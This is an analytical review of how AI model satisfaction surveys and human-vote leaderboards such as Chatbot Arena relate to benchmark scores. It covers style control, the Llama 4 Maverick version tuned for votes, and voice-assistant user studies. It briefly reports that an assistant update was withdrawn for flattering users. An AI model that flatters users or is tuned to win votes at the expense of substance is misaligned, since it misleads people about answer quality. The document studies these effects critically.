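In August 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reported a consumer survey by the polling company YouGov in which Claude scored 56.2 and Gemini 46.5. YouGov collected the answers in the UK between 1 March and 31 July through BrandIndex, its daily survey of opinions about brands. The score is the percentage of a tool's current and former users who say they are satisfied with it, minus the percentage who say they are dissatisfied. Claude's 56.2 could mean, for example, that 70% were satisfied, 13.8% were dissatisfied and the rest were neither.

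*Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (Sellers, 2026) gives the results for current users separately. The next table compares these results with scores on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates by combining several benchmarks. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the scores as of 7 June, about the middle of the survey period.

| Assistant | Best model's benchmark score | Satisfaction, current and former users | Satisfaction, current users only |
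|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 61.4 | 56.2 | 74.5 |
| ChatGPT | 60.2 | 46.0 | 66.6 |
| Gemini | 57.2 | 46.5 | 64.2 |
| Grok | 53.2 | 24.6 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek | 51.5 | 35.1 | 77.2 |

When former users were included, satisfaction followed the benchmark order fairly closely, with a rank correlation (which compares positions instead of scores) of 0.8. Among current users alone, the correlation was zero, because DeepSeek moved from fourth place to first in satisfaction. The scores imply that about two-thirds of the people who rated DeepSeek had stopped using it, compared with about a third for Claude and ChatGPT. A survey of current users alone would have missed most of the people who were disappointed with DeepSeek. With only five assistants, however, neither correlation is strong evidence.

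The benchmark order was also changing during the survey. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the top three models on 17 July came from three different companies and were within three points of one another. When YouGov published its results in August, the four best-scoring assistants in the table were in the same order as in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63, and AnotherWrapper's *Artificial Analysis Index* (2026) lists the best models from OpenAI, Google and Grok's developer at 59, 56 and 54. However, many consumers use free versions, which may run weaker models than those at the top of a benchmark.

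Claude's first place may also depend on how YouGov asked the question. In YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), which draws on the same tracker, 30.0% of UK AI users named ChatGPT as their preferred tool and 4.3% named Claude. ChatGPT also led when all AI users said which tools they thought gave accurate information. Only 37% had heard of Claude, so most could not have named it in answer to either question.

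American surveys rank the assistants differently. In YouGov's US results, reported in Sellers's *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*, Claude scored 59.3, ChatGPT 53.5 and Gemini 51.3. *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction*, from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), puts Gemini first with 76 out of 100, followed by Microsoft's Copilot with 74 and Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each. The ACSI survey covered 2,711 adults, but only 44% had recently used any AI platform, so the ratings for some of the six platforms probably came from few people. ACSI also found that reliability and trust in data security influenced satisfaction most, which is further evidence that users still do not take a working product for granted.

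Sellers notes that Copilot's version for office software runs on OpenAI's GPT models, so comparing Copilot with ChatGPT is a rough way to separate the effect of the product from that of the model. In the UK, Copilot scored 37.2 and ChatGPT 46.0, which suggests that the rest of the product matters. But Zou found that employers or schools provided most of Copilot's paid plans, so many of its users had not chosen it. Copilot also scored slightly higher than ChatGPT in the ACSI survey. Everyone in these surveys knew which brand they were rating, so reputation could have affected the scores even where two assistants gave equally good answers.

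## Chatbot Arena: separating style from substance in users' votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the website Chatbot Arena in April 2023 as part of a group called LMSYS. The site later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. A user types a request, two randomly chosen models answer side by side, and the user picks the better answer or marks the pair as tied or both bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, which prevents brand reputation from affecting users' judgements. Because users write their own requests, there is no answer key, and a vote can reflect anything the user noticed. In 2024, the researchers began to estimate how much length and formatting affected the votes.

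### From votes to scores

A simple win percentage would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things people have compared in pairs. Each AI model gets a strength, β, and the formula assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

Two equally strong models each win half the votes when compared with each other. A computer searches for the strengths that best fit all the votes at once. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, each result implies a difference in strength of about 0.41. A should therefore be about 0.81 stronger than C and beat it in 69% of votes, even if users have never compared the two.

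Arena then rescales the strengths so that a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes. The leading models are much closer than that. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* records that on 22 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first for text with 1517 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 21st with 1485. With a 32-point lead, Gemini would win only about 55% of votes between the two, so even a slight preference for one style of answer can move a model many places.

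### Adding style to the formula

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, examined whether style explained why OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many people expected. LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headers, lists and bold passages.

For each of these features, it compared the two answers with the formula

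z = normalize((a − b) / (a + b))

where a and b are the values for the two answers. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the fraction is 20/1020, or 0.02, but between answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 20/60, or 0.33. The post does not define "normalize", but in a regression it usually means rescaling a feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, as in PARADISE. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, a 650-token answer would be one unit longer than a 350-token answer.

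LMSYS then added the four features to the Bradley-Terry formula, each with a coefficient γ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

and estimated the strengths and coefficients together. The regression can tell a model's strength from its wordiness because no model always writes answers of the same length. If a model wins more often when its answer happens to be the longer one, the formula attributes that extra success to length.

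| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more, other things equal | Coefficient without length in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, one extra unit of length gives an answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.249), or about 56%, of winning an otherwise even vote. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 37 points between first and 27th place in the October 2026 ranking, although the coefficient comes from much older votes.

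The last column shows that the coefficients depend on which features the formula includes. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists included part of the effect of length and more than tripled.

This is the same approach as PARADISE, except that PARADISE also measured separately whether the caller's task had succeeded, and Arena has no such measure. A model's style-controlled strength includes correctness, tone, a confident manner and anything else that wins votes, apart from the four features.

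### How the 2024 rankings changed

The next table gives some models' ranks before and after each correction. Models could tie, and at least five shared sixth place before the correction.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
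| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On a subset of harder requests, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and Grok-2-mini from fifth to 13th. These changes fit the two puzzles that LMSYS started from. But LMSYS did not compare either ranking with correctness scores, so the 2024 analysis does not show whether the corrected ranking followed correctness more closely.

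LMSYS cited an earlier correction for length in AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted the judge's preferences partly from the difference in length, and calculated what the preferences would have been if the answers had been equally long. This raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena had not yet corrected its own ranking for length, so the judge had probably favoured long answers even more than Arena's users did.

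### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of the chatbot's side of each conversation, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted for fun.

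The 64% is a plain win rate. If stronger models also tend to be more cheerful, some of the advantage comes from their strength. However, a positive tone still had a strong effect in regressions that took each model's strength into account, with or without the formatting features. After the full correction, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. (In the same month, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.)

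### A version of Llama 4 tuned for votes

Meta had released Llama 4 Maverick earlier that month and promoted its second place on Chatbot Arena, but the version ranked there was not the one Meta released. According to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*, Meta admitted that the Arena version was "optimised for conversationality". LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the version's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

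With style control, the experimental version fell from second to fifth place. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Tone and emojis may explain more, but Meta could also have changed the substance of the answers.

The released model did better on correctness tests than its Arena rank suggests. The Decoder reports that it scored 49 on Artificial Analysis' index in early April, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four points behind DeepSeek's V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. These scores are for the released version, so they do not show whether tuning for conversation made the experimental version more or less accurate. The episode is good evidence that a developer can gain many places in the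 Arena by tuning a model for votes, but it does not establish that such tuning makes a model less correct.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top. He said Meta preferred to judge its models by what users of its own products reported and did.

The episode also drew attention to private testing. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the Arena before releasing Llama 4 (discussed in Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). Testing many versions can raise the best score by luck alone. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

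Arena's rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions of a model privately. But a developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also treats pre-release scores as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes, which should remove most of the effect of luck on the score.

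### SEAL Showdown and the effect of waiting

A second leaderboard showed similar preferences among people in the middle of a conversation. The data-labelling company Scale AI runs a chat application that occasionally offers users a choice between two replies, one from the model they are already using and one from another. Users can decline before seeing the replies, and they learn the models' names only after choosing. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry formula that controls for length, formatting and how long each reply took to load.

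The left-hand reply won only 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer richer formatting and, more surprisingly, the slower reply, whereas longer calls had gone with lower satisfaction in the telephone trials and the programmers in the Wizard of Oz study had complained about waiting.

Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. The slower replies may instead have been better in ways the formula did not measure. Some of the models could reason for longer before replying, and Scale AI found that this helped on difficult requests.

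The choice of controls had a large effect on some ranks:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

OpenAI's o3 rose four places when Scale AI controlled for formatting alone. Scale AI had not asked o3 to format its replies and used them as they arrived from OpenAI's servers, often without formatting. The corrected rank is more useful here for a developer choosing a model to build on, because a short instruction might be enough to fix the formatting.

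### Is style part of quality?

One argument against removing style from the scores is that users benefit from it. Headings make a long answer easier to search, a numbered list suits a recipe, and a friendly tone may be what someone wants from a conversation. If a ranking is meant to predict which assistant people will like, removing these qualities makes it worse. LMArena itself has described tone, formatting and emotional resonance as components of preference, alongside helpfulness.

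LMSYS notes that explaining the reasoning step by step may make an answer both longer and better. If a model wins votes by showing its working in mathematics problems, the regression does not distinguish this extra text from padding, so style control may take away credit the model deserves. For this reason, LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. Researchers could, for instance, show users the same content in a plain or a formatted version and compare the votes.

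Critics of the votes worry more that an attractive answer hides mistakes. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had models write deliberately flawed answers and asked crowd workers, experts and LLM judges to compare them. Together, the three groups rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

Wu and Aji then had the judges rate accuracy separately from other qualities. This made the LLM judges noticeably better at judging factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' ratings. This suggests that the crowd workers had often missed the errors, since a separate question about accuracy should have helped if they had seen the errors but cared more about other things.

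Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with about half of them. Its post *LMArena is a cancer on AI* attributes this to voters who skim the answers and reward length, formatting and emojis. Surge AI sells human evaluations of models, so it has a commercial interest in the matter. Its reviewers also relied on their own judgement rather than checking every answer against a known solution, and they were judging answers to other people's requests.

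Most Arena votes come early in a conversation, when a user has had little chance to discover mistakes. In the 140,000 votes that LMArena (2025) released in July, about 70% were the first vote of a session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later votes, while Google's Gemini models did worse. But in a continuing session, new models take over from the winner of the previous vote, and Gemini models did better when the earlier answers came from other Gemini models. We therefore can't conclude that these shifts happened because users became less swayed by style.

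The two sides partly want different rankings. Someone choosing a companion for casual conversation may want tone and formatting to count, while someone who needs medical information has more reason to want them excluded. Style control does not fully meet the second need, because a wrong but plausible answer can still win the vote against a correct one of the same length and format. Users who prefer longer answers in a single comparison also may not want them every day, since length was a cause of complaints about Tencent's live assistant.

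### One ranking for many users

An average over all voters may also hide differences between them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times. They compared each person's ranking with the overall ranking, leaving out models the person had never rated. The votes came from a dataset of 33,000 conversations that LMSYS (2023) collected between April and June 2023.

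With Bradley-Terry scores, the average rank correlation was 0.04, not significantly different from zero, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With scores from Elo, a rating system from chess, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals, and that the Bradley-Terry method picks up more of their personal preferences.

The small number of votes per user can explain at least part of this. Users had written 59 different requests on average, and the votes covered 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's comparisons. With so few votes, a Bradley-Terry score can become extreme, for example when a model has lost every comparison. Elo changes a score by at most 32 points per vote, so models with few votes stay close to their starting value. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between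 0.04 and 0.43 comes from the methods, not from differences in users' tastes.

Researchers could separate taste from noise by splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models on each half. If the two rankings agreed with each other but not with the overall ranking, the user would have stable preferences of their own. Different tastes are plausible. Gârbacea and colleagues found that users asked about very different topics, and someone who mostly asks for code may need a different model from someone who writes stories.

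### Arena's default ranking in late 2026

Arena's default text ranking controlled for style as of 28 October 2026, according to LLM Reference. This is consistent with Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which says that in August 2025 Arena made the ranking without style control the default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control, so readers can still see which models users preferred before the correction.

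Arena has also corrected for other influences on votes. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons between two models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left and models made by the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each effect.

The default correction apparently still does not adjust for tone or emojis. The data LMArena released in July 2025 included length and formatting counts for style control, and the changelog does not show tone or emojis being added between then and late October 2026. So a cheerful manner can probably still raise a model's default score.

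## Voice assistants: benchmark scores against 776 rated conversations

Chatbot Arena has no answer key, so its votes can't be used to measure how closely users' preferences follow correctness. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested 18 voice assistants on a large benchmark, then had people talk with seven of them and rate the conversations. Some systems process sound directly. Others are pipelines, in which one program transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply and a third program reads it aloud.

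### Forty tasks and ten-minute conversations

The benchmark combines 40 tasks from five existing collections, with almost 16,000 items. The tasks included transcribing speech, answering trivia questions, recognizing a speaker's emotion and calling the right software function. Gan and colleagues put the results of each task on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them, so that every task counted equally. The average is mostly a correctness score, though one task measures response time and five measure how good the voice sounds.

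Each of 776 native English speakers in the United States had one ten-minute conversation with a randomly assigned system. About 20% of participants chatted freely and 40% worked through a topic, such as planning a week of healthy meals. The other 40% had to get the assistant to do something in a simulated environment, such as book a flight. Participants then gave five ratings from 1 to 6. Naturalness included whether replies were suitably short, response quality included accuracy and helpfulness, and task effectiveness meant how well and how efficiently the assistant helped them reach their goal.

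| System | Benchmark score | Overall satisfaction | Understanding | Naturalness | Response quality | Task effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 0.575 | 4.98 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 5.12 | 4.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.589 | 4.66 | 5.19 | 4.22 | 4.94 | 4.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini (pipeline) | 0.498 | 4.51 | 5.16 | 4.13 | 4.77 | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.575 | 4.21 | 4.87 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.39 |
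| Voxtral Small | 0.507 | 3.98 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 0.466 | 3.69 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 4.30 | 4.18 |
| Ultravox | 0.384 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.55 |

### How closely satisfaction followed the benchmark

Across the seven systems, benchmark scores and overall satisfaction had a correlation of 0.851. This is a model-level correlation, so the sample size is seven, not 776. The usual way to find a confidence interval is to convert *r* into

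z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert the two results back. Here z is 1.26 and the margin is 0.98, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.98. The true agreement could therefore be weak or almost perfect. Much of the correlation also comes from Ultravox, which was last on both measures. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.72.

GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575 on the benchmark, but their satisfaction ratings were 4.98 and 4.21. Each was rated in more than 100 conversations, so the difference of 0.77 is far too large to be chance. Qwen's users complained more than average about long replies, but being less pleasant to talk to probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Qwen was behind on all four specific ratings and the gap was smallest for naturalness.

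A better explanation for much of the difference is that the benchmark gave little weight to requests for actions. Such requests made up about 40% of the conversations, but function calling is only one of the benchmark's 40 tasks and contributes 2.5% of the score. When participants asked for actions, GPT-4o-audio completed 68% of the required steps and Qwen 37%. Satisfaction with the two systems differed by 1.07 points in these conversations and, judging from the published averages, by about 0.55 points in the others, so the choice of tasks does not explain the whole difference.

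### An earlier study with weaker agreement

*Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison that Held and Yang also worked on, found much less agreement. In that study, 484 people spoke requests, read two anonymous written answers to each and chose the better one. The study compared the ranking from their 7,500 votes on six systems with 20 speech benchmarks. No single benchmark had a rank correlation above 0.49 with users' preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o came first on more types of task than any other model, yet users preferred a pipeline of the speech recognizer Whisper and the small language model Llama 3 8B.

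For comparison, the rank correlation in the HUMANS data is about 0.81. One likely reason for the difference is that Gan and colleagues averaged 40 tasks, while the 0.49 is the best result for a single benchmark. Li and colleagues also chose the six best of the systems they tested, which left out the weak ones that make a ranking easy to predict. They combined the benchmarks in a regression, which gave an *R*² (share of variance explained) of 0.30. But that regression predicted users' choices between pairs of answers, so its *R*² can't be compared with the square of 0.851.

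The pipeline probably won because few requests depended on how the user sounded. In a sample of 100, half were knowledge questions, which need only a transcript. Users also read the answers on a screen, which put some systems at a disadvantage. GPT-4o was the only one tuned for spoken conversation, and brief replies that work well aloud may seem to lack detail when read. When Li and colleagues examined 100 of the reasons users gave, 31% mentioned the level of detail, and users generally wanted more. Only 11% mentioned accuracy. Another 11% mentioned how human the answer seemed, but some of these users preferred an assistant that did not pretend to have opinions.

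### Frequent complaints and heavy ones

In the HUMANS results, naturalness had the lowest average of the four specific ratings for every system, and the complaints were mainly about conversational faults. Yet across the 776 conversations, naturalness had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction.

Gan and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort participants' comments. Of the 741 people who left comments, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction or suggested an improvement. The table shows the most common complaints among the 621 and some less common ones for comparison. One comment could fall into several categories.

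| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow replies | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Replies too long | 17.2% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |
| Incorrect or unreliable information | 4.7% |

At least one of the three conversational faults (robotic speech, stilted conversation and long replies) appeared in 56.7% of the comments. The paper also gives a figure of 78.9%, which is the sum of the three categories and counts some comments more than once.

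The correlations with overall satisfaction were 0.781 for task effectiveness, 0.773 for response quality, 0.669 for understanding and 0.626 for naturalness. A count of complaints measures how often people notice a fault, while a weight measures how much their overall rating changes with it. Suppose that in 100 conversations a robotic voice bothers 40 users and lowers each of their ratings by 0.3 points, while a failed task bothers 20 users and lowers each of their ratings by 2 points. The voice draws twice as many complaints, but it lowers the average rating by 0.12 points, compared with 0.4 for the failed tasks.

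Many of the complaints about speech were mild. One participant said, "I would have liked maybe a little side chatter." The study also encouraged criticism by telling participants on the rating page to be critical and to reserve a 6 for outstanding experiences, and by paying them an extra 25 cents for giving feedback.

GPT-4o-mini was tested in two versions, a pipeline and one that produced speech directly. Of the pipeline's dissatisfied users, 50.6% called it robotic, compared with 40.2% for the direct version. But the pipeline's satisfaction rating was 0.82 points higher. The direct version had worse problems, including a voice or language that changed during the conversation, which 30.9% of its dissatisfied users mentioned.

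Because the four ratings overlap, their separate correlations exaggerate what each contributes. The published figures are enough to calculate a regression like the one in PARADISE, which gives these approximate weights:

| Rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| Task effectiveness | 0.37 |
| Response quality | 0.26 |
| Naturalness | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.14 |

Naturalness had roughly half the weight of task effectiveness. Gan and colleagues write in one passage that users weight naturalness and efficiency at least as heavily as correctness, but in another they conclude that users put task completion and response quality first. Their correlations fit the second claim better.

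The weights have limits, though. The same person gave all five ratings within a few minutes, so their mood could have affected them all. This may be why the four ratings together explain just over 70% of the variance in satisfaction, much more than the PARADISE formulas did. "Task effectiveness" is also the user's opinion, and it is close to a direct rating of satisfaction. Five of the seven systems used the same synthetic voice, so the study provides little evidence of how much people would value a much better one.

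The low rate of complaints about incorrect information does not mean that the answers were accurate, because participants had little time or reason to check them during a ten-minute assignment. Made-up facts and sources were the most common frustration in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey, whose respondents had used their assistants for months.

### Completed steps in the tool-calling tasks

In the conversations where the assistant had to act, a program checked which steps it had completed, which allows a comparison with firmer evidence than opinion. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) found that only 13 of 91 works on evaluating voice agents checked actions or their results.

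| System | Steps completed | Task effectiveness | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 67.7% | 4.77 | 4.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini (pipeline) | 64.1% | 4.64 | 4.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2% | 4.34 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 55.7% | 3.80 | 3.52 |
| Voxtral Small | 44.0% | 2.91 | 3.03 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.6% | 3.93 | 3.73 |
| Ultravox | 30.1% | 2.58 | 2.50 |

Across the seven systems, steps completed and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.87. Gan and colleagues point out that the GPT-4o-mini pipeline completed more steps than Gemini, and GPT-4o-mini-audio more than Qwen, yet users were less satisfied with them. Each system had only 35 to 45 of these conversations, and both differences in satisfaction are small enough to be due to chance. Still, GPT-4o-mini-audio completed about 50% more steps than Qwen, a difference that is probably real, with no visible gain in satisfaction.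 Its unstable voice may have cancelled out the advantage.

Qwen's users also rated it 3.93 for task effectiveness, a full point above Voxtral's score, although Voxtral completed slightly more steps. The paper does not explain the difference.

Two features of the study probably strengthened the link between completed steps and satisfaction. A panel on the screen showed participants which steps the assistant had completed, so they were less likely to mistake a failure for a success. They also earned an extra dollar if they completed the assigned task. Someone who asks an assistant at home to move an appointment has no such panel or bonus, and may not learn until later that the appointment wasn't moved.

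### Do users mind waiting?

GPT-4o-audio had the highest satisfaction, but its dissatisfied users were also the most likely to complain about delay (38.6%, against 23.0% overall). Gan and colleagues conclude that users tolerate delays for quality. That is plausible, but the percentages are shares of the dissatisfied comments, so a system with few other faults will have a larger share of complaints about delay. Only 15.3% of Ultravox's dissatisfied users mentioned slow replies, perhaps because they had more serious problems to report. Satisfaction with GPT-4o-audio might also have been higher if it had been faster.

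*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which 54 people talked with animated characters that replied after different delays. 57% preferred the character that took 1.5 seconds, and 61% disliked the one that took 6.5 seconds. Each figure would have been about 33% if delay had made no difference. So people mind waiting, even if they will accept it from a better assistant.

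Developers may have to choose between accuracy and a good user experience, because looking things up and reasoning take time. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer voice systems on simulated customer calls and scored accuracy and experience separately. To pass on accuracy, a system had to leave the database in the right state, stay faithful to its instructions and say details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass on experience, it had to speak at the right time, move the conversation forward and keep its replies short.

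No system passed more than half of its calls on both measures. The most accurate, a pipeline built around GPT-5.4, passed 50% on accuracy but under 1% on experience. The three most accurate pipelines took more than five seconds on average for replies that required a lookup. Two pipelines with better experience scores took less than 2.7 seconds but passed only about 21% of calls on accuracy. The conflict between accuracy and experience may be avoidable, since OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, which processes speech directly, passed 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience.

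The experience score came from timing rules and LLM judges, and no caller rated the conversations. The score may overstate how much delay matters to users. In the HUMANS study, every system waited for two seconds of silence before starting a reply, and participants still rated the best one almost 5 out of 6.

### Reweighting the benchmark

Gan and colleagues also tried to predict satisfaction better by giving some benchmark items more weight than others. Their formula is

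predicted satisfaction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a system's score on one item, each w is the weight of that item and b is a constant. With 100 items and only seven systems, ordinary regression could find weights that fit any set of ratings perfectly, even random ones. They therefore used ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, α(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). The penalty keeps the weights small unless larger ones make the predictions much better.

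With 100 selected items, the predictions had a correlation of 0.978 with actual satisfaction, and the plain benchmark score had one of 0.851. Gan and colleagues left out each system in turn, fitted the weights on the other six, predicted all seven, calculated the correlation across all seven and averaged the results. The two numbers are not comparable, because six of the seven predictions in each round were for systems whose ratings they had used to fit the weights.

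Using the study's actual ratings, a method that memorized the six known ratings and guessed their average for the seventh system would get an average correlation of about 0.91, even without the benchmark.

Gan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and include a fairer test in an appendix. They fitted the weights on five systems and predicted which of the other two had more satisfied users. Over all 21 possible pairs, the predictions were right 88.3% of the time with the weighted items and 82.8% with the same items unweighted, an improvement of about one pair in 21. With 100 randomly chosen items, the weights made the predictions worse (75.7% against 83.0%), so the method also depends on choosing the items carefully.

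Regression weights that predict users' preferences well may not show what users care about. In the regression by Li and colleagues, the benchmark most strongly associated with users' preferences was guessing a speaker's age from a recording. Every model scored below chance on it, and hardly any of the users' requests can have depended on it. Li and colleagues suspect that the scores reflected some other systematic difference between the models. If so, training an assistant to guess ages better would not make its users happier.

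## Experiments on formality, chattiness and extra questions

The regression weights for voice assistants cannot show how much users would gain from a change of manner alone, because the seven systems differed in many ways. Researchers can test this more directly in an experiment by giving people versions of one assistant that differ in manner but have the same abilities, then comparing the ratings. In practice, changing the manner often also changes what the assistant tells the user, which limits what most of the experiments can show.

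### Informal and formal chatbots

In *Too Informal?*, Liebrecht, Sander and van Hooijdonk (2021) asked 122 people to imagine they were customers of a furniture company and to use its chatbot for tasks such as changing an order. The chatbot had two versions that followed the same script. One wrote informally, with emoticons, contractions and words like "woohoo", and the other formally. Participants then rated the conversation on scales from 1 to 7.

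People rated the informal chatbot as warmer and more human, by 0.83 points on average. But they rated the quality of the interaction 0.26 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −0.71 to 0.19). Informality may have lowered quality ratings moderately, but it is unlikely to have raised them much.

Liebrecht and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect came through the feeling of human contact. It splits the effect into two parts:

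total effect = a · b + direct effect

Here a is the effect of informality on felt human contact, and b is how much the quality rating rises with each extra point of human contact when formality is the same. The direct effect is what informality does when human contact is the same. With their estimates, this gives

−0.26 = 0.83 × 0.27 − 0.48

Informality therefore seems to have raised quality ratings by 0.22 points by making the chatbot feel warmer, and lowered them by 0.48 points in some other way. The split is less certain than the total because the researchers controlled the chatbot's language but only measured how warm it felt. People who enjoyed the conversation may have rated both warmth and quality highly, which would make b too large and the direct effect too negative.

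Two of the same researchers, Van Hooijdonk and Liebrecht (2021), describe a similar experiment with 98 people booking trips in *Chatbots in the tourism industry*. Informal language again felt warmer, and this time it also seems to have improved people's opinion of the company. Adding the published direct and indirect effects gives a gain of about 1.2 points for an invented travel agency and 0.9 for a well-known one. In the furniture experiment, the gain in opinion of the brand was only 0.13 points and not significant.

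One reason may be that the travel chatbot was more informal, with about three informal touches per message. The questions participants answered probably mattered too. They rated whether the company was communicative, respectful, empathetic, committed and friendly, and a warm tone affects some of these ratings almost by definition. They did not rate the quality of the conversation, so this result does not contradict the furniture result.

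Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, let people set a chatbot's manner themselves. They gave 327 office and technical workers sliders for formality, empathy, sociability, humour and how much the chatbot presented itself as a person, and had them try it for seven uses. For most traits, the average setting was around the middle of the scale, but it varied by use. People wanted more formality for customer service and coding, more empathy for wellbeing, and less of a human persona for coding. The settings show which manner people liked best, but not how much less satisfied they would be with another.

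### Short and chatty replies

*Keep it Short* (Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 2022) compared short replies with full sentences by having 72 people make eight requests to a voice assistant. They found the short replies about as useful and likeable as the full sentences, and more efficient, especially after commands. The researchers concluded that users should be able to adjust the length of replies.

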